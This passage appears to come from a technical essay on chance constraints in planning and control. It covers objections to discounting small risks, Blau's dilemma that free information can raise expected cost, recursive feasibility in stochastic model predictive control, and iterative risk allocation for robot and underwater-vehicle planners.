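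The objection applies to a chance constraint when the plan doesn't use up the allowed risk. If both paints meet the limit and cost the same, a planner that counts cancer only in its constraint has no reason to prefer the safer one. If the limit is tight enough that relaxing it would allow a better plan, the planner does prefer the safer paint. Using the ignored risk as a tiebreaker fixes the case where the paints cost the same, but the planner would still reject the safer paint if it cost one cent more. Kosonen points out that discounting rules with tiebreakers also violate dominance in more complicated cases.

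Lundgren and Stefánsson set aside the question of which risks to accept. A patient may knowingly accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine does a lot of good. A chance constraint lies between ignoring a risk and accepting it. The planner calculates the risk, as the patient does, but allows any plan within the risk budget, however small the benefit.

Another objection is that small risks add up. In one of Kosonen's cases, someone fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person enjoys the excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, but the bullet will probably hit someone. The shot would satisfy a separate limit on each person's risk but violate a joint limit on the chance of hitting anyone.

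A joint limit only moves the problem to a larger scale, though. A company with 10,000 robots, each with a 0.1% risk budget per year, can expect up to ten failures a year. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that applying a threshold locally can mean treating a nearly certain death as negligible, while applying it to a whole population over time requires predictions that nobody can make. I think this dilemma is less severe for a single space mission, which has a definite end and a risk that the planner can add up, than for a regulator approving one chemical after another. Aven and Seif have defended the principle as useful in practice, according to Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

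Beckstead and Thomas consider a more careful rule, tail discounting. With a threshold of 1%, it ignores the best 1% and worst 1% of cases for each option and averages the rest, using the ignored cases only to break ties. For harms, this is very close to a chance constraint, which also disregards how bad the outcomes are within the worst 1%.

They object that tail discounting makes tiny differences in probability near the threshold matter more than any difference in severity. The rule implies that a year of suffering for 10⁸⁰ people, with a probability just below the threshold, is no worse than an hour of suffering for one person with a very slightly higher probability. A chance constraint that counts any suffering as a failure has the same implication, since it allows the first and forbids the second. The constraint would also make the dying person refuse the devil's eleventh trade no matter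 how many years the devil added. This seems to me the most serious objection for engineers, because it applies whenever failures vary in severity, and estimating the risk more precisely doesn't help.

The objection that discounting depends on how finely one describes the outcomes doesn't apply to a risk budget on the total probability of failure. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers the objection inescapable for discounting. Pruss (2022) illustrates the problem with a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N. The game is clearly worth playing, but every result is improbable, so an agent that ignores improbable results has nothing left to consider.

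Pruss also considers discounting outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold, but objects that this doesn't determine which ones to drop. A risk budget doesn't specify which failures to allow either. The optimizer allows those whose prevention would worsen its objective most, which for the heating oil company were failures in the winters with the highest demand.

The remaining objection is that discounting small probabilities exposes an agent to a money pump. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, if you prefer X to Y, you should still prefer X when there is some fixed chance that you will get Z instead of either. Kosonen explains that discounting breaks this axiom because mixing gambles can push an outcome's probability below the threshold, and that an agent can then end up paying for something it could have kept for free.

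The same can happen with a harm cap. Suppose the rover has a 1% risk budget, the ledge now has a 1.5% chance of a fall, and there is a 50% chance that the team will cancel the trip. A plan to use the ledge if the trip goes ahead has a total risk of 0.75%, so it is allowed. Once the team confirms the trip, the risk is 1.5%, and a planner that applies the full budget again switches to the long route. If it foresees this switch, it will give up two hours now to commit itself to the ledge, though it could have used the ledge without losing that time by sticking to its original plan.

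Ono, Pavone and colleagues' method avoids this if the rover follows the original policy, which the planner can compute in advance and store as a table. The penalty for failure then stays fixed throughout the mission. A planner that reapplies its full risk budget whenever it learns something lacks this protection, and extra information can even make its decisions worse.

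## When more information makes a chance-constrained decision worse

Free information can raise a planner's expected cost when the planner must satisfy a chance constraint. Without such a constraint, a planner that minimizes expected cost can't expect to lose from free information, because it can always ignore what it learns. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, Blau (1974) gave an example in which sample data raised the planner's expected cost and perfect information raised it even more. Bordley and Pollock (2008) call this Blau's dilemma in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*.

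The value of information is the expected saving from having it before deciding. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) describes the value of perfect information as an upper bound on what a planner should spend on any survey. In Blau's example, the survey and perfect information both have negative value, and the value of perfect information is lower, so the bound fails.

### A company that does better not knowing

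Suppose a company must buy capacity at a cost of 1 per unit. Demand has a 95% chance of being 10 units and a 5% chance of being 100 units, and the company must have at least a 90% chance of meeting it. Ten units are enough in 95% of cases, so the company buys 10.

Now suppose the company learns the demand before it buys, and has to satisfy the constraint after each message. It buys 10 units if demand will be 10, and has to buy 100 if demand will be 100. On average it buys 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5 units, which is 4.5 more than it buys without the information, even though the information is free.

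Without the information, the company could ignore the case of high demand, because a 5% risk of shortage is within the 10% limit. Once it knows that demand will be 100, buying 10 units is certain to cause a shortage and therefore violates the limit.

Imperfect forecasts can be better or worse than perfect ones:

| Forecast | Average purchase | Chance of a shortage | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
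| None | 10 | 5% | – |
| Detects 60% of high demand, no false alarms | 12.7 | 2% | −2.7 |
| Perfect | 14.5 | 0% | −4.5 |
| Detects all high demand, false alarms in 45% of low-demand cases | 53.0 | 0% | −43.0 |
| Detects all high demand, false alarms in 50% of low-demand cases | 10 | 5% | 0 |

The forecast that detects 60% of high demand reproduces Blau's pattern, since it does less damage than a perfect one. The forecast with 45% false alarms is by far the worst. Each alarm raises the chance of high demand to 10.5%, just over the limit, so the company buys 100 units almost half the time. With a slightly worse forecast that gives 50% false alarms, an alarm raises the chance to only 9.5%, so the company acts as it did before and saves 43 units compared with the 45% forecast.

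Perfect information removes a 5% chance of a shortage at an expected cost of 4.5, or 90 for each shortage avoided. That could be a bargain, but the company's objective assigns no value to avoiding shortages that the budget allows.

### Why free information is normally harmless

A constraint that applies after each message can prevent an informed planner from doing what it would have done without the information. For example, the company isn't allowed to buy 10 units once it knows that demand will be 100. The usual argument that information can't hurt assumes that the planner still has all its earlier options. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds the same condition for agents who work with a range of probability distributions instead of a single one. Information can hurt them only if they aren't free to ignore it. The paper also credits Wakker with showing how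 violating the independence axiom, as probability discounting does, can make an agent averse to information.

Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, explain the problem geometrically. Each action's expected cost is a straight-line function of the probability of failure. An unconstrained planner always picks the action with the lowest line, so its cost follows a curve that never bends upwards. Information replaces the current probability with several possible new ones that average out to it, and on a curve of this shape the average cost can't rise. A chance constraint puts a jump in the curve. For the capacity company, the cost is 10 when the chance of high demand is at most 10%, and 100 when it is higher.

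### The dispute from 1975 to 1987

Charnes and Cooper replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They separated the dilemma into two claims, that perfect and sample information both have negative value and that perfect information is worth less than a sample. They noted that Blau had derived both claims from what he called a "basic" model, and complained that he had only hinted at his broader objections, which concerned Bayesian and classical statistics. The decision rules in their heating oil work may offer a way to avoid the dilemma, because a planner can apply a constraint to such a rule as a whole instead of after each observation.

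Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, made a wider attack. They compared chance constraints with recourse models, in which the planner can correct a bad outcome afterwards but has to pay for it. Such a model minimizes the cost of the initial decision plus the expected cost of the corrections, as in Gaivoronski and Nazareth's *Combining G-Programming and Sampling Techniques for Stochastic Programs with Recourse*. If the capacity company can cover a shortage at a price of q per unit, it chooses its purchase x to minimize

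x + q × E[max(D − x, 0)]

where D is demand and E is the average, as before.

Suppose q is 10. Beyond the first 10 units, an extra unit costs 1 and saves 10 if demand is high, so it pays for itself when the chance of high demand is above 10%. The company therefore buys the same amount as it would under the chance constraint, whatever the forecast. But every forecast now has a value of zero or more, because the model counts what the company saves by avoiding shortages. Perfect information is worth 40.5, the forecast that detects 60% of high demand is worth 24.3, and the one with 45% false alarms is worth 2.0.

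This helps to explain the distinction, which Hogan and colleagues took from Garstka, between mathematically equivalent and economically equivalent models. They argued that moving from recourse models to chance constraints loses much of what is useful in practice. They reviewed published applications, found little evidence that people used chance constraints with enough care, and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

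Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) that their critics had condemned the whole method on the basis of a very simple artificial example, and had analysed even that wrongly. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan and colleagues called this point tangential and stood by their conclusions. The negative values for the capacity company follow from arithmetic, whoever was right about that example. Recourse models, however, share the usual drawback of penalty methods that someone has to set the size of the penalties.

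The argument then turned to whether a utility function could remove the dilemma. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, considered a planner who knows the general form of a probability distribution but has to estimate its parameters from a sample. Jagannathan derived the value of the sample for recourse models, then used a utility function to obtain similar results for chance-constrained ones. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that this produces a different problem. A planner who maximizes expected utility doesn't expect to do worse with more information, but that doesn't refute Blau's example, in which the planner isn't maximizing expected utility.

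Jagannathan's *Response* (1987) gave a counterexample to LaValle's claim that the utility function had to be linear in one of its arguments. Nau then reviewed the exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint.

LaValle's main objection still holds despite the argument about linearity. The recourse model with q = 10 leads to the same purchases as the chance constraint, but a company that minimizes only its purchase cost still loses 4.5 by learning the demand. Pricing shortages removes the dilemma by changing the company's objective.

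Bordley and Pollock propose another objective, maximizing the probability that the design meets every constraint and also reaches an uncertain target, such as a cost the client can afford. If the affordable cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, the capacity company has a 90.25% chance of success without information and a 92.75% chance with perfect information. Engineers may find this easier than choosing a utility function, but it also gives up the fixed limit on shortages.

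### One limit for the whole plan

The company can keep its chance constraint and avoid the dilemma by applying the constraint once, to its whole plan across all possible messages. A plan that ignores the messages has the same overall chance of a shortage as before, so it remains acceptable, and free information can't raise the lowest expected cost. If the company may also randomize, perfect information is never worth less than a sample, because the company could use it to simulate a sample and act on that.

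The drawback is that the company may buy only 10 units even when it knows that demand will be 100, because its overall chance of a shortage is still only 5%. It can save more by buying nothing in that case, since a shortage of 100 units counts the same as a shortage of 90. The average purchase then falls to 9.5, so the information is worth 0.5, but only because the company buys nothing when it learns that demand will be 100.

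*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem for a rover in a cave. The rover prefers tunnel A, which has a 50% chance of being rocky, to tunnel B, which is certainly clear. Rocks cause wheel damage with a cost of 10, and the expected cost may not exceed 5, which here amounts to a 50% limit on the chance of damage. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If it detects rocks in tunnel A, the expected cost of going in rises to 8, which is above the limit, but the optimal plan can still send the rover through. This is because the limit applies to the expected cost calculated at the start, where the lower cost when the sensor detects no rocks offsets the higher cost when it does. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

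Replanning after bad news can leave the rover worse off, as with the ledge. In a simplified version of the cave, heading for tunnel A has an expected reward of 12, and a safer opening move offers 10. But a rover that heads for A and replans after bad news switches to tunnel B, and earns less than 10 on average.

To fix this, they require that the cost so far plus the expected future cost stay within the limit after every possible history. They prove that an optimal plan then never needs to randomize and remains optimal as the rover carries it out. In their tests, these plans earned rewards competitive with those of the original method.

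But this remedy again applies the limit after each message, so it brings back Blau's dilemma. Without a sensor, the rover may always take tunnel A. With the sensor, it has to avoid tunnel A half the time, so it earns less reward, although its chance of damage falls from 50% to 10%. If a designer wants the limit to hold after every message and places no value on reducing risk below it, free information will sometimes reduce the planner's reward.

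Recent work on risk measures such as CVaR studies the related question of whether an agent will still want to follow its plan later. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) distinguishes a time-consistent policy, whose remaining steps are still optimal at each later time, from dynamically consistent preferences, which agree with each other over time. Such preferences guarantee a time-consistent policy only if the optimal policy is unique. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs a separate risk measure for each stage so that a policy stays optimal throughout.

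The capacity company could do something similar by setting a separate limit for each message, allowing a 100% chance of a shortage if demand is high and 5.3% if it is low. These limits average 10% when weighted by the probability of each message. The company has no reason to abandon its plan later, but only because the limits allow a shortage every time demand is high.

This could also matter in court. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the law usually treats recklessness, which means knowingly exposing others to a risk, as worse than negligence. A company that buys nothing after learning of high demand can't claim it didn't know.

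### Paying not to learn

A company that has to satisfy its constraint after each message would pay up to 4.5 to avoid learning the demand, and up to 43 to avoid hearing the forecast with 45% false alarms. Anyone who has the forecast could demand money for keeping quiet, and then so could a second person with the same forecast. This works only if the company can't refuse to listen. The company also avoids a real expense each time it pays, so this isn't quite a money pump.

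A chance constraint can also make poor information look too valuable, and this mistake may be more dangerous. Suppose the chance of high demand is 11% instead of 5%. Without information, the company has to buy 100 units and never has a shortage. A perfect forecast would cut the average purchase to 19.9 units, so it is worth 80.1 units. Now suppose the company instead uses a test that detects only 11% of high-demand cases and gives no false alarms. If there is no alarm, the chance of high demand falls to 9.9%, just under the limit, and the company may buy only 10 units. The average purchase drops to 11.1 units, so this poor test is worth 88.9 units, more than the perfect forecast. The chance of a shortage rises from zero to 9.8%. Every probability here is correct, but a manager who can choose the test has an incentive to pick one that brings the risk just under the limit. Satellite operators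 may face a similar temptation, because worse tracking data can lower a computed collision probability.

Pozzi and colleagues describe a case where a regulation creates both incentives. A manager is responsible for a structure that may be about to fail. A failure would cost the manager three times as much as a repair, so without the regulation the manager would repair the structure only if the chance of failure were above a third. Society puts the cost of a failure at ten repairs, so the regulation requires a repair whenever the chance is above 10%. If the current estimate is just below 10%, the manager would pay up to 14% of the repair cost to prevent an inspection. If it is just above 10%, the manager would pay up to 56% of the repair cost for the same inspection, because it might remove the obligation to repair.

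Less informative inspections can have an even larger effect. When the data are almost irrelevant, the manager would pay up to 35% of the repair cost to avoid them or to get them, depending on whether the current estimate is above or below the limit. If the limit is close to zero, the amount can approach the full cost of the repair. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) extends the analysis to a series of decisions.

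These figures come from a model with assumed costs, so they don't show how often real managers avoid inspections. Pozzi and colleagues do mention one case, described by Rayner, where an environmental clean-up project took few field samples so that the results would be less likely to contradict a computer model that predicted success.

They suggest replacing the limit with payments that align the manager's costs with society's. In their example, the manager pays a fine of about four times the repair cost after a failure and receives a 30% subsidy for a repair. The manager then chooses to repair at about the same 10% level, and the expected fines cover the subsidies under their assumptions about how many structures are at risk. The sudden jump in cost disappears, so the manager no longer has a reason to avoid free information. A regulator that prefers to keep the limit can require inspections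 instead, so that the manager can't choose to remain uninformed.

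## Stability of probability limits in controllers that replan

When a robot measures its position before every move, each measurement changes the estimated risk of what lies ahead, so a plan that met a chance constraint before a measurement may violate it afterward.

Stochastic model predictive control (stochastic MPC) combines replanning with a chance constraint. Suppose a robot is driving beside a wall and picks up a random sideways error at every step. The errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the robot can steer at most 10 cm away from the wall per step. The controller repeats this loop:

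1. Measure the distance to the wall.
2. Predict how the robot's position could vary over the next few steps under each possible plan.
3. Choose the cheapest plan that keeps the risk of hitting the wall within the limit, here 1% at each step.
4. Carry out the first move of that plan.
5. Discard the rest of the plan and start again.

By the Gaussian formula, the robot has to aim for a point at least 23 cm from the wall at the next step.

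### Jumps at the limit

Suppose a robot can go through a gap at a cost of 10, or go round it without risk at a cost of 100. With a 1% risk budget, it takes the gap if the estimated risk is 0.99% and goes round if it is 1.01%. A change of 0.02 percentage points in the estimated risk therefore raises the cost tenfold. The rover's choice between the ledge and the long route jumped in the same way.

Replanning makes the jump in behavior at the limit more troublesome, because the risk estimate changes with every measurement. If the estimate wavers around 1%, the robot may set off for the gap, turn back and set off again. A designer could let the robot keep to its chosen route until the estimated risk reaches 1.2%, but that would raise the real limit to 1.2%.

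When a controller can adjust its plan gradually instead of choosing between separate routes, its cost usually rises gradually with the required probability, until no plan meets the limit. Bartos, Didier and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees*, simulated a weight on a spring with limits on its speed and on the force applied to it. When they raised the required probability of respecting each limit from 65% to 75%, the average cost of an existing type of controller rose from 73.86 to 75.66. At 80%, that controller had no admissible plan.

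### Running out of admissible plans

A controller has recursive feasibility if having an admissible plan now guarantees that it will have one at the next step. The robot beside the wall lacks this property. Suppose it aims for 23 cm and an error pushes it 12 cm towards the wall, leaving it 11 cm away. Even if it steers away as hard as it can, it can only aim for 21 cm, which is too close. Any error of more than 10 cm towards the wall leaves the robot without an admissible plan, and such errors occur 16% of the time. The chance of hitting the wall is 1%, so the robot is 16 times as likely to run out of admissible plans as to crash.

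Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues (2015) explain the cause in *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*. The probability of a future violation depends on the current state and the time remaining, so it changes from one step to the next even if the controller follows the same plan. The robot's original plan allowed a small chance of ending up 11 cm from the wall, but once the robot is there, the probability of that outcome is 1.

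Designers can guarantee recursive feasibility if they assume that errors have a maximum size. One method is to tighten the limits, which keeps planned positions further from the wall than the risk budget alone requires. In a common version that Lorenzen and colleagues describe, the margin covers the worst possible error at every step except one, where it covers 99% of errors. Suppose the robot's error at each step never exceeds 30 cm and it doesn't correct errors along the way. Five steps ahead, it needs a margin of 4 × 30 + 23 = 143 cm, compared with 52 cm if the controller treats all five errors as random.

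Lorenzen and colleagues avoid most of this extra caution with a constraint on the first step. Before the robot sets out, a computer finds the states from which an admissible plan will always exist, as long as errors stay within the assumed bound. The controller then accepts a first move only if the robot will still be in one of these states after the worst possible error. Later steps can use the smaller random margins. A designer can also choose how likely the rest of the old plan is to remain usable. Requiring it to remain usable after every possible error restores the more cautious method.

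The proof covers linear systems with independent, bounded errors and enough control to recover from them. The robot here doesn't have enough control, because it can steer only 10 cm per step. A run of 30 cm errors would push it into the wall whatever it did, so the set of safe states is empty.

With Gaussian noise, no finite margin is enough. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) describes recursive feasibility as generally unattainable for such noise, and therefore assumes bounded disturbances. However, *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) shows that a system can meet a limit on its total probability of failure over unlimited time, even with unbounded disturbances, if the chance of a first failure falls fast enough. This can happen when the disturbances shrink as the system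 settles.

### Renewing the risk budget

A controller can also stay within its limit in every plan and still take far more risk than intended. Suppose a trip lasts 100 steps with a total risk budget of 1%, and the controller plans ten steps at a time. A tenth of the budget, 0.1%, looks like a fair share for each plan.

However, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, prove that in the worst case the controller uses its whole share of the risk on the first step of every plan. It then discards the nine safer steps that follow and makes a new plan with a fresh 0.1%. After 100 steps, the chance of a collision is 9.5% if the risks are independent. If the controller gets a fresh 1% for each plan instead, the chance is 63%.

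Huang and colleagues address this by having the controller track a risk budget. After each move, it subtracts the risk it has just taken, including the risk of a collision if it has to brake at the next step. If no plan fits within the remaining budget, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. Designers can also add a small amount to the budget at every step, so that the allowed risk grows with the length of the trip. Huang and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within this allowance, provided that the model's probabilities are right and the vehicle starts with an admissible plan. They also count a stopped vehicle as safe, which is reasonable in a freight yard but doubtful on a motorway.

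In *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, Wang and Gros (2021) require each new plan to be at least as likely as the previous one to finish the mission safely from the current state. The controller can keep the previous plan, so a plan that meets this requirement always exists.

Suppose a vehicle starts with a 99% chance of finishing safely. There is a 10% chance of a gust that would reduce this to 90%, and without the gust the vehicle is certain to be safe. The new plan then needs only a 90% chance of success after a gust, but 100% if there is none. The average is still 99%, so the guarantee holds over many missions. Under the same rule, the rover whose trip had a 50% chance of being cancelled could have kept to its ledge once the team confirmed the trip.

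Wang and Gros also let each new plan have a slightly lower chance of success than the old one, but these reductions can compound. If each of 99 updates may multiply the probability of success by 0.9999, the first plan needs a 99.985% chance of success to guarantee 99% overall. The rule also doesn't reward a higher chance of success than the old plan's. After the gust, the controller may choose a plan with a 90% chance of success even if a plan with a 95% chance scores only slightly worse on the controller's objective.

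### Indirect feedback

Knaup and Tsiotras (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, find that existing methods for handling unbounded errors relax either the safety limits or the requirement that each plan start from the measured state.

With indirect feedback, the controller keeps track of an imaginary robot that is unaffected by errors, applies the safety limits to that robot's path, and steers the real robot towards it. Because errors can't move the imaginary robot, if its path is admissible at the start, an admissible path exists at every later step. The real robot's measured position still affects the choice of path, but only through the cost function.

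The margin comes from a probabilistic reachable set, a region that contains the real robot's error at a given step with at least the required probability. If the robot corrects half of its error at each step, the standard deviation of the error settles at 11.5 cm. Keeping the imaginary robot 27 cm from the wall then limits the real robot's risk to 1% at every step. This assumes that the robot can always make the correction, but correcting half of an error larger than 20 cm would take more than its 10 cm of steering.

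Hewing and Zeilinger, in *Indirect and Direct Feedback in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, compared this method with direct feedback, which reapplies the limit from each newly measured state. They ran 5,000 simulations of 200 steps for each controller. The system was a chain of five quantities, each the rate of change of the one before. The limit allowed a 16% chance of a violation at each step.

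| Controller | Average cost | Highest violation rate at any step | Number of very large control inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 28.6 | 15% | 10 |
| Indirect feedback | 28.7 | 16% | 11 |
| Direct feedback | 30.0 | 0.02% | 183 |

Direct feedback produced one violation in a million simulated steps. It has to keep the risk within 16% from every state, even after bad luck. From most states the risk is far lower, so the overall violation rate is too. Similarly, the capacity company made larger purchases and had fewer shortages when it applied the limit after every message. Hewing and Zeilinger deliberately chose a case in which the best unconstrained controller already met the limit, so that they knew the optimal result. The advantage of indirect feedback may be smaller in other cases.

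Knaup and Tsiotras consider linear systems that change over time, for which a single correction rule may not work. Their controller starts each plan from the previously predicted distribution of states and chooses new correction rules as it runs. They prove that it can keep finding a plan if each plan ends in a region where the system can stay however it changes. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) proves a similar result for a joint chance constraint over time, using margins computed in advance.

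*Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses a set of distributions that contains the true distribution of errors, so the exact distribution needn't be known. If an admissible plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, whatever errors occur. Unlike ordinary indirect feedback, the method requires errors at different times to be independent. A steady crosswind lasting several steps would violate this assumption.

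### Fixing the flat tire

In *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025) object to guarantees that refer back to the state when control began. A driver who had good reason to expect no punctures still has to fix a flat tire. Similarly, a controller shouldn't plan as if the system were still where an earlier plan expected it to be when the system has been pushed far outside its limits.

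*Measured-state conditioned recursive feasibility for stochastic model predictive control* (2024) describes an oddity of indirect feedback. A controller may reject a state as infeasible at the start of a trip but accept the same state later.

This objection is strongest against controllers that replace the measured state with a predicted one whenever the measured state has no admissible plan. It is weaker against indirect feedback, which still steers by the robot's real position, although the safety limits apply only to the imaginary robot. The guarantee over many trips is correct, but it gives little reassurance about a robot already 11 cm from the wall. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) partly answers the objection. Its guarantee refers to the most recent measured state that had an admissible plan, rather than to the start.

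Fiacchini and colleagues always plan from the measured state and relax the limits when necessary. Their controller enlarges the allowed region by some factor, and a heavy penalty keeps that factor close to the smallest that works. The robot 11 cm from the wall would plan as if the wall were 2 cm farther away and steer away as hard as possible. They also discuss relaxing the required probability instead. The robot would then accept a 1.8% risk of hitting the wall at the next step rather than 1%, so a loss of feasibility can be mild.

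The controller provably always has a plan that meets the relaxed limits. On average, the relaxation needed to continue the previous plan doesn't increase from one step to the next, and under further conditions the need for it disappears in the long run. The proofs assume a linear system, an exactly measured state and independent errors that average zero. The controller needs to know the variances and correlations of the errors, but not the shape of their distribution. Without knowing the shape, it has to use a larger reachable set, which must extend 4.5 standard deviations in each direction to contain a two-dimensional error with 90% probability, compared with 2.1 if the error is known to be Gaussian.

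The method also has to be able to relax the limits on the control input, and a real motor may not allow that. Fiacchini and colleagues simulated a vehicle on a line, with its position and speed limited to 40 units in either direction and its acceleration to 10. It started at the edge of the allowed region, moving at top speed, where a standard controller had no admissible plan. They compared three ways of treating the first acceleration, with 1,000 runs of each:

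- With no limit on the first acceleration, the average cost was 9,999. The position and speed stayed within the region that the controller treated as safe, but the first acceleration exceeded its limit in every run.
- With a soft limit, which the controller could relax, the average cost was 11,552.
- With a hard limit, the average cost was 15,460, and the vehicle was outside the safe region for the first four steps in every run. The proof that a plan always exists no longer applies in this case.

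They then compared the version without a limit on the first acceleration with a controller that falls back on its earlier prediction. When the vehicle started well inside the allowed region, the average costs were almost identical, at 2,951 and 2,956. When it started near the edge of the region where the standard controller has a plan, the costs were 8,584 without the limit and 11,085 with the fallback. Measuring the real state therefore helps most near that edge, which is consistent with the flat-tire argument. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain if the motor had a fixed maximum.

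### Updating the limit in hindsight

Bartos and colleagues use every measurement in the limits without restarting the controller from the original probability. At each step, the controller uses the errors observed since its previous plan to calculate the probability that this plan would respect each limit at each future step. The new plan must match or exceed these probabilities. Wang and Gros apply the same principle to a whole mission with a fixed end, whereas Bartos and colleagues apply it to separate limits over an unlimited number of steps.

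Their controller also chooses how strongly to correct future errors each time it replans, instead of following a fixed rule. For linear systems with independent Gaussian errors, they prove that the controller always has an admissible plan if one exists at the start, and that the system then satisfies the original chance constraints.

The new controller and indirect feedback were first tested on the weight on a spring with only a limit on its speed, which had to hold with 80% probability. Both met the limit across 50,000 simulated sequences of errors. The new controller reduced the average cost from 76.71 to 74.07, but took about 7 milliseconds to compute each plan instead of 1.4. When a limit on the force was added, only the new controller had an admissible plan at 80%.

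Most of this improvement came from the flexible corrections. A version that updated the limits but used a fixed correction rule did slightly worse than indirect feedback, with an average cost of 75.74 compared with 75.66 when both limits had to hold with 75% probability. Updating the limits also leaves part of the flat-tire problem unsolved. If the errors so far make the previous plan certain to violate a limit at some step, the required probability for that step falls to zero and the limit no longer applies there. For much the same reason, Ho and colleagues' rover could drive into a tunnel that was probably rocky.

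### Tests in simulation and on hardware

The simulations by Hewing and Zeilinger, Fiacchini and colleagues, and Bartos and colleagues draw errors from the distribution that the controller assumes, so they don't test whether its guarantee holds for errors from other distributions.

Very strict limits are hard to check even when the model is right. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) requires a simulated quadrotor to avoid obstacles with 99.9% probability. The test consists of 1,000 flights of about two seconds each. Even 1,000 flights without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure was below 0.3%. Confirming the 0.1% limit would take about 3,000 failure-free flights.

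Some recent proofs cover a wider range of errors. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) gives guarantees for any error distribution, again provided the controller has an admissible plan at the start.

Experiments on hardware are rarer. *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) reports that chance constraints held in simulation and on a real system, but describes the experiments as illustrations. The noise in the tests differed very little from the noise used to set the margins, and the guarantee depends on an error bound that nobody can know in advance. The method plans a whole path beforehand, and the paper mentions replanning only as a possible extension.

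Huang and colleagues tested their replanning controller in two simulated driving experiments, where it was both safer and less cautious than the alternatives. They then demonstrated it on a real autonomous tractor-trailer, which had to avoid another truck. The demonstration shows that the method can run on a heavy vehicle, but measuring a small probability of collision would take far more driving.

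## Simulated tests of robot planners that divide up a risk budget

Splitting the risk budget equally leaves risk unused at steps where no obstacle is near, and iterative risk allocation moves it to steps where it helps. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) introduced the algorithm with the example of a race car, which saves time by passing close to the wall at a corner but gains nothing by driving close to it on a straight.

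Ayton and Levine (2016), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, describe the steps:

1. Give every limit an equal share of the risk budget.
2. Convert each share into a safety margin and find the best path that stays outside all the margins.
3. Find the limits that bind, meaning that the path touches their margins.
4. Take some of the unused risk from each limit that doesn't bind.
5. Divide this risk equally among the limits that do bind, then return to step 2.

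The algorithm stops when the path no longer improves, or when all or none of the limits bind. Step 2 involves no random quantities, so an ordinary path planner can carry it out.

Suppose the car passes five points where it could hit a wall, with a total risk budget of 1%. Its sideways error at each point is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 50 cm. Splitting the budget equally allows a 0.2% risk per point, which requires a margin of 144 cm. The fastest path runs exactly 144 cm from the wall at the corner. At the other four points it stays 177 cm from the wall, where the risk is only 0.02%, so 0.18% is left unused at each.

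In the first round, the algorithm takes 0.09%, half of the spare risk, from each of the four points and gives the total of 0.36% to the corner. The corner's share rises to 0.56%, and its margin shrinks to 127 cm. If the path elsewhere stays the same, each of the other points still has 0.09% to spare. The second round moves half of that, which raises the corner's share to 0.74% and cuts its margin to 122 cm. Further rounds bring the share towards 0.92% and the margin towards 118 cm.

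The algorithm never cuts a share below the risk that the current path takes at that point, so the current path remains available. Ono and Williams use this to prove that no round makes the plan worse. However, the algorithm can miss the best division of risk. If the path uses its full share of risk at two corners, the algorithm gives them equal amounts of the freed risk, even if passing closer to one would save ten times as much time as passing closer to the other.

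### An underwater vehicle

Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on a simulated underwater vehicle mapping the floor of Monterey Bay. The vehicle gets more detailed data closer to the bottom, so the planner minimized its average height over 100 seconds, with a 5% limit on the chance of hitting the seafloor. The planner took 4 seconds to compute a plan with an average height of 55 metres. In 100,000 simulated runs, the vehicle hit the seafloor 3.7% of the time.

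An older method based on ellipsoids kept the vehicle at an average of 99 metres, and the vehicle almost never hit the bottom. Dividing the risk equally is less cautious than that method, so reallocating risk accounts for only part of the 44-metre gain. A third method, which planned around 20 random samples of the errors, took eight minutes, and its plan failed 8.5% of the time, which exceeded the risk budget.

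### The p-Sulu Planner

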